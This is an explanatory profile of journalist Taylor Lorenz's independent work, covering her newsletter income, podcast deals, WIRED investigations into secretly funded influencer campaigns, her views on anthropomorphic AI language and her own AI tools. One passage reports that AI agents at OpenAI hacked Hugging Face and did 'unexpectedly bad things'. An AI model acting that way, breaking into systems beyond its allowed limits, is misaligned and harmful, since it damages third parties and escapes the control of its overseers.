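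User Mag's audience grew quickly. Lorenz advertised more than 40,000 subscribers on an early version of the home page. By late December 2024, less than three months after the launch, it had passed 50,000, and she was aiming for 100,000 by 2026. An unsigned, undated profile on the website YesPress later put the number of free readers at 99,000, which is plausible but weakly sourced.

None of these figures shows how many people pay, which determines almost all of the income. At $9 a month, a list of 50,000 would bring in $54,000 a year before fees if 1% of readers paid, and $270,000 if 5% did. The first would be a modest living after the costs of editing, design, travel and health care, while the second could support a small staff.

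Depending on readers also creates a pressure that a salaried reporter feels less directly. CJR's *Free Range* (2025) gives two examples from her first year or so. An essay about public anger at health insurers, written after a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, brought her biggest rise in subscriptions until then. Her later WIRED investigation of a liberal group's payments to influencers lost her a number of subscribers, because many of her readers were used to seeing her criticise the right. She described this as "team sports."

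She published the WIRED article anyway, which is some evidence that subscribers do not dictate her work. But this is only one case, and outsiders can't see the stories a writer decides not to pursue. Mehdi Hasan, a former MSNBC host who founded the media company Zeteo, told CJR that independent journalists still depend on their audiences and may avoid telling them what they don't want to hear.

### Power User and the Vox deal

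Power User began while Lorenz still worked at the Post. Axios' *WaPo tech columnist Taylor Lorenz launches video podcast with Vox Media* (2024) described it as a weekly video and audio show in which she would discuss one main subject with guests and cover the week's technology news. She called it "fundamentally a chat show" and hoped it would send listeners to her articles in the Post.

Vox Media, a publisher with its own podcast network, distributed Power User but did not buy it. The company's partnerships with podcasters also covered strategy and ways to make money, and Lorenz said she chose it for its infrastructure and its other technology and business programmes. Bose reports that Lorenz now owns all of her content, which would include Power User.

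Semafor's *Taylor Lorenz and Vox are parting ways* (2024) reported on 8 December 2024 that Vox was ending the partnership, which was due to expire at the beginning of 2025. Lorenz's comments on the UnitedHealthcare killing four days earlier had set off a furious argument, but Semafor said Vox had made its decision before then. She had already announced that she was looking for a co-host and moving the show away from interviews.

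People with knowledge of Lorenz's podcast deal with Vox Media told the New York Post that it was ending, according to *Vox Media is Ending Its Podcast Deal with Taylor Lorenz* (2024), an article on the conservative site Hot Air. Lorenz denied this in a post on the social network Bluesky, which the article reproduced. She wrote that Vox "did not 'end its deal' with me", and said that she and Vox were discussing a new format for early 2025, when her contract ran out, and that Vox would help her with it.

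Both sides said the contract would expire in early 2025, but they differed on whether Vox had already decided not to renew it. Semafor's report and the New York Post's sources make it likely that Vox had, though Lorenz could still have been discussing some other arrangement with the company. She had no apparent quarrel with Vox, which she told Semafor was "the best podcast network out there", and she didn't need its permission to continue. A biography on Omidyar Network's website, written after she left The Washington Post, still describes Power User as a weekly podcast and lists 153,000 YouTube subscribers and 542,000 TikTok followers for her.

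### Work for other outlets, and what it pays

Lorenz also writes for other publications. She became a contributor to Zeteo in January 2025, according to a critical profile by Ryan Zickgraf published on the opinion site UnHerd in September 2026. Her freelance investigation for WIRED fits the plan she described at launch, since an established magazine can provide the editing and legal support that a one-person newsletter lacks. Passionfruit's *When Pros Go Indie…*, published the day she left the Post, announced that she would write some introductions for its newsletter about the creator business. She was still writing articles for the site in May 2025.

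Her pay from each of these outlets is not public. In December 2025 she told CJR that she was earning more than she had as a full-time employee of a mainstream outlet, but that the work lacked stability. She did not break down her income by subscriptions, freelance fees, the podcast and sponsorships. She said she had been offered a few brand deals that posed no conflict with her reporting, including a 2025 campaign for DeleteMe, which removes people's personal details from data brokers' records.

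## What has she reported and argued since going independent, including on AI?

Lorenz's two largest investigations since leaving the Post, both published in WIRED, concern political groups that paid people to post without telling the audience where the money came from. She had covered an earlier version of paid political posting in 2020, when Michael Bloomberg's campaign bought memes on Instagram, but those posts prominently named Bloomberg.

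### Chorus and the Democratic creators

On 27 August 2025 WIRED published *A Dark Money Group Is Secretly Funding High-Profile Democratic Influencers*. "Dark money" means political spending by groups that need not disclose their donors. The group was the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large liberal nonprofit, which paid for a programme run by Chorus, the nonprofit arm of the influencer marketing company Good Influence. Conservative outlets immediately picked up the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Dark Money Group Allegedly Bankrolling Democrat Social Media Influencers in Secret* repeated WIRED's main figures: payments of up to $8,000 a month, and a June drive to recruit dozens of creators with at least 13 million followers between them.

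Lorenz, who had seen the contracts, reported that they barred creators from disclosing their relationship with Chorus or the fund and required them to arrange interviews with politicians through Chorus. Creators also needed written permission to spend programme money on content for or against a candidate. Don Heider, who runs an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, told WIRED that if a contract forbids disclosure, "it's pretty simple, you can't take the money". The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics reproduced his remark in *A Dark Money Group Is Secretly Funding High-Profile Democratic Influencers*.

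The rule about candidates is the least damning of these terms and has an innocent explanation, since a nonprofit of this type has to limit and track its election spending. The rule about interviews is more troubling, because it put a funder between creators and the politicians they were supposed to question. The secrecy is the worst, because it kept viewers from learning about the money and deciding for themselves how much it mattered.

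Chorus and several of the creators disputed the story. Brian Tyler Cohen, the YouTube host who co-founded Chorus, and David Pakman, another host, said nobody told participants what to say. That may well be true, but Lorenz's main charge was that creators had hidden the money. A donor who picks people who already agree with him also has little need to tell them what to say.

Some criticism of the creators came from their left. The socialist magazine Current Affairs interviewed Lorenz alongside its digital editor John Ross, a former producer on Pakman's show, and titled the interview *How Top "Progressive" Influencers Compromised Their Independence*. On the right, the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside Dem Dark Money Behemoth Arabella Advisors' Failed Attempt* argued that the contract put control ahead of authenticity, the quality that had made independent hosts popular.

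Nobody has shown who originally provided the money. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, explained that the fund houses many projects within its own legal entity, so a donor can support one of them without the public learning which. The Free Beacon named the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss as a major donor to the fund but admitted that it was unclear who was paying for Chorus.

The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2026) pursued the matter in a letter to the founder of the Creator Collective, a new nonprofit. According to the letter, the founder registered the nonprofit in Washington on 21 November 2025, in what the committee took to be an "organizational scramble" around Chorus. On 16 December the Sixteen Thirty Fund told the committee that Chorus was "not an independent legal entity" but one of the fund's projects. The committee's majority had an obvious interest in embarrassing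 Democrats, but the fund's own answer confirms the link at the centre of Lorenz's article.

### Build American AI

In May 2026 Lorenz reported in WIRED on a similar operation with different politics. The money came originally from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them). Fortune (2025) described it at its launch as a $100 million network, backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that would support AI-friendly politicians of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections. The super PAC promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

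*The Influence Machine*, a newsletter commentary on Lorenz's findings, reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments by the time of her article. It lists Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investors Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Ron Conway as backers. The super PAC funded an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which ran the influencer campaign.

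Build American AI approached creators through marketing agencies, and Lorenz reported offers of $5,000. The agencies wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, particularly those making "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content. This was a shrewd choice, because people who follow a mother for her recipes or holiday photos have much less reason to be on guard than people who follow a political commentator, who expect political arguments and may wonder who is behind them.

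The agencies also told creators to praise American AI and warn about Chinese AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the suggested warnings were about threats to jobs, data privacy and national security. One script ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

Viewers did not learn who had paid for the posts. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a statement from a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, called them "undisclosed influencer ads" from a network funded by OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. That is slightly imprecise, because donations from Brockman and Lonsdale as individuals are not donations from OpenAI or Palantir. A creator can also disclose that a post is an advertisement without disclosing who is behind it. Who is behind it matters more here, because viewers could not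 tell from a label reading only "ad" that AI investors were paying for a warning about their Chinese competitors.

When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative answered on its behalf. Leading the Future had always said it would work with both parties, so it was not improper for a Republican to speak for a campaign aimed at left-leaning women. But the operative's role suggests why the organisers preferred to have lifestyle creators deliver the message.

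Lorenz established how the campaign worked, but her reporting doesn't measure whether it changed anyone's mind about AI or China. Because the sponsor was hidden, followers could not tell sincere worry from paid messaging. That doesn't make the message false, and people can sincerely worry about Chinese technology companies and data privacy.

### What she has said about AI

A dispute that began with a security incident drew Lorenz into the argument over how to describe AI. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of it in "plain English". He wrote of secret AI "civilizations" that rose and were wiped out, and of agents that "felt" time passing and "wanted" things. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called this "dangerously misleading".

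Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, sorted the objections into three groups. Some critics thought the wording went beyond the evidence, some thought it shifted blame from the company to the machine, and others feared it would prepare the public to grant AI systems a moral standing they had not earned. The complaint predated the incident. In June, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had noted in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* that critics accused such language of inflating claims and setting misleading expectations.

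Lorenz responded in User Mag with *What Are We Supposed to Call This?*, arguing that writing about AI as if it were a person shapes public opinion and, through it, policy. Established news organisations were also moving away from such language. That September, the Associated Press told journalists that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand", as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. The AP advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

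Her argument is plausible, and the Build American AI campaign gives it some indirect support, since wealthy investors evidently thought public opinion about AI was worth paying for. But it doesn't settle which words to use. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied to the critics that there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. If he is right, cold technical language also shapes opinion for the worse. The choice is then a question about AI more than about journalism, because it depends on which description better predicts what the systems will do.

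Lorenz has also said that she is not "a huge AI safety booster", referring to the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. She was harsher in a September 2026 profile in The Free Press, the site Bari Weiss founded. According to Zickgraf in UnHerd, she said she mourned a future in which people squander AI because "a bunch of doomsday cultists keep getting media tours".

That is an insult. It suggests she thinks the benefits of AI are large and its gloomiest critics get too much airtime, but it gives no reason to think those critics are wrong. Objecting to human-like language doesn't show they are wrong either. Seth, who strongly disliked Patel's wording, said in the same post that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that the incident showed a need to massively improve testing and containment. Lorenz's remarks don't show how dangerous she thinks advanced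 AI might become or what she thinks governments should do about it.

### How she uses it

In July 2026, Lorenz was the first guest in Substack's *Model Behavior*, an interview series about how writers use AI. She said she spends about $300 a month on AI tools and probably uses DeepSeek, a Chinese model, more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Lorenz uses AI before and after recording her video show, Power User. When she is new to a subject, she picks an expert she trusts and asks a model to collect everything that person has said about it. For an episode on Chinese open-source models, she chose Alex Stamos, a security specialist. She runs further searches on Gemini and Grok, then has Claude organise the results. She records the conversation without AI and without writing questions in advance. Afterwards, a script she built with Claude Code transcribes the video. She gives the transcript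 to five models, which each propose titles, thumbnails and a description, and she edits the ones she likes. The process takes several days, and she puts out two episodes a week.

Lorenz spends her remaining time, which she put at about 5%, on the newsletter. She said that her articles are "100% human-written" and that she chooses the 30 to 40 items in her news rundown herself. Claude sorts them into categories, not very well, and she corrects the results. However, the newsletter usually opens with the video description, which starts as a model's draft. A subscriber may well read some machine-written sentences before anything Lorenz wrote, although she has been open about this. She believes in telling readers how she works, and complained about journalists who attack AI all day in public and then ask their group chats for help with the latest Claude tool.

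Lorenz also blames AI for lost income. She said she had lost about a quarter of her income and, at the current rate, would have lost half by the end of 2026. Seven months earlier, she had said she was earning more than she had in her old full-time job. When she asks people why they cancel, many say they now get their information from AI. Readers do not always give their real reasons for cancelling, and she has no comparison with similar newsletters, so the share of the loss that AI caused is uncertain. But her explanation makes sense, because most of her newsletter consisted of recommendations, and she concedes that AI can search the internet for stories better than she can.

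She still supports people getting their information from AI and thinks millions find it useful. She described the people who run technology companies as self-interested and "often bad actors". She suggested that AI billionaires follow the example of Craig Newmark, who has given heavily to journalism after his site Craigslist took away much of local newspapers' advertising, but she did not think it was the companies' job to save journalism.

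The loss of income is already affecting what she covers. She told Substack that every big investigation had cost her thousands of dollars and that political coverage put off advertisers. She was therefore moving towards more basic technology stories, and she expected to expose less political wrongdoing. If she keeps to that, she may publish few more stories like those on Chorus and Build American AI.

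### Age verification and anonymity

Her other main subject is free speech online, which she covers in a regular Friday episode. In *Stop Feeling Helpless About AI*, a User Mag post from May 2026, Lorenz said she was going to London to look for activists fighting what she called online "age" verification, and then to Berlin to speak about anonymity at re:publica, a conference on digital culture.

Lorenz's main objection, which she signals by putting "age" in quotation marks, is that a website cannot identify the children among its visitors without checking the adults too. A law meant for teenagers therefore makes everyone prove something about themselves before they can read or post. If the proof is an identity document or a face scan, somebody then holds a record that can link a person to what they look at online. The people with the most to lose are those who need to speak anonymously, such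 as whistleblowers, abuse victims and gay teenagers in hostile families. *Do Tech Billionaires Want Us Dead?*, an episode of the Team Human podcast with Lorenz as guest, raises the question of whether the online safety bills in Congress are "a Trojan horse for mass surveillance".

Stored records are a real danger. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had submitted them to a contractor, mostly to appeal decisions about their age. It is harder to show that surveillance is the purpose of these laws, because many of their supporters are parents who just want to keep children away from pornography or strangers.

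Those supporters can reasonably reply that shops check the age of people buying alcohol, and few customers regard that as the end of their privacy. Online, a separate company can do the check and tell the website only that the visitor is over 18. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. The majority reasoned that the state may keep such material from children, that doing so requires some way to tell who is a child, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

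This works well for pornography, which the law has long kept from minors. It is weaker for social media, where most speech is lawful for readers of any age and an anonymous account may be someone's only safe way to speak. Private methods of checking age are also only as reliable as the companies running them, and a law that permits these methods does not guarantee that websites will use them. Lorenz has a strong objection to broad laws that cover ordinary conversation, but the threat of surveillance would not be enough to make her case against a narrow law that forbids keeping the data.

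Her critics can point out that she ended a woman's anonymity when she named the owner of Libs of TikTok. This is compatible with her defense of anonymity, since a reporter identifying one influential person is very different from a government making everybody identify themselves. But she evidently does not think anonymity outweighs every other interest.

### The remarks about Luigi Mangione

In April 2025 Lorenz discussed Luigi Mangione on a CNN programme presented by Donie O'Sullivan. Mangione was awaiting trial for the murder of Brian Thompson, the UnitedHealthcare chief executive, and had attracted devoted fans. Lorenz said it was hilarious to see millionaire pundits shocked that anyone would admire a murderer, in a country that gives murderers Netflix shows. She said women especially would see Mangione as revolutionary, famous, handsome, young and smart, and as someone who seemed like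 "this morally good man, which is hard to find".

Conservative outlets reported that she had called Mangione a morally good man, but in context she was probably describing how his female admirers see him. She introduced the list as what these women feel, and the word "seemed" distances her a little further from the claim. But "which is hard to find" sounds like her own aside, and she said nothing to separate herself from the admirers. She was plainly giving her own opinion when she mocked the pundits.

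People were also inclined to interpret her uncharitably because of what she had said in December 2024. On the day of the killing, she wrote on Bluesky about a different insurer's policy, "And people wonder why we want these executives dead". A few days later, she told Piers Morgan that she, along with many other Americans, had felt "joy", but then backed off, saying perhaps it was not joy. Those statements are better evidence of her own feelings than the CNN interview, and it is fairer to criticize her for them.

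### The charge that she serves the attention economy

The Free Press profile surprised people who remembered Lorenz as a critic of other people's speech. In it, she praised the First Amendment, called America "the best country" and said that Elon Musk had improved X, which she had once called "the Nazi app". Zickgraf responded in UnHerd that Lorenz had "found another way to keep people talking about Taylor Lorenz", under a headline comparing her to the YouTube star MrBeast.

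He argues that Lorenz hasn't changed sides because she has always been loyal to the internet itself. She reportedly spends almost 17 hours a day there, and he calls it her "preferred model of civilization". He reads her 2018 essay on personal brands as an early business plan and her feuds with other streamers and journalists as part of the business.

There is some truth in this, because the prompt that Lorenz gave Substack is clearly designed to attract attention. It instructs a model to act as a "YouTube growth strategist", find a video's most controversial claim and write titles that appeal to shock, conflict or fear. It also forbids invented facts and promises that the video doesn't fulfil.

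She had already offered a partial answer in the same interview, two months before Zickgraf wrote. She said that she could make far more money by ranting every day that AI was evil or fake, and that some people had become millionaires that way. "Adding nuance to these conversations is not profitable," she said. Calling people "doomsday cultists" is not nuanced, so her choice of stories supports her better than that remark does. She lost subscribers over the Chorus investigation, and someone who cared only about attention would have found an easier target.
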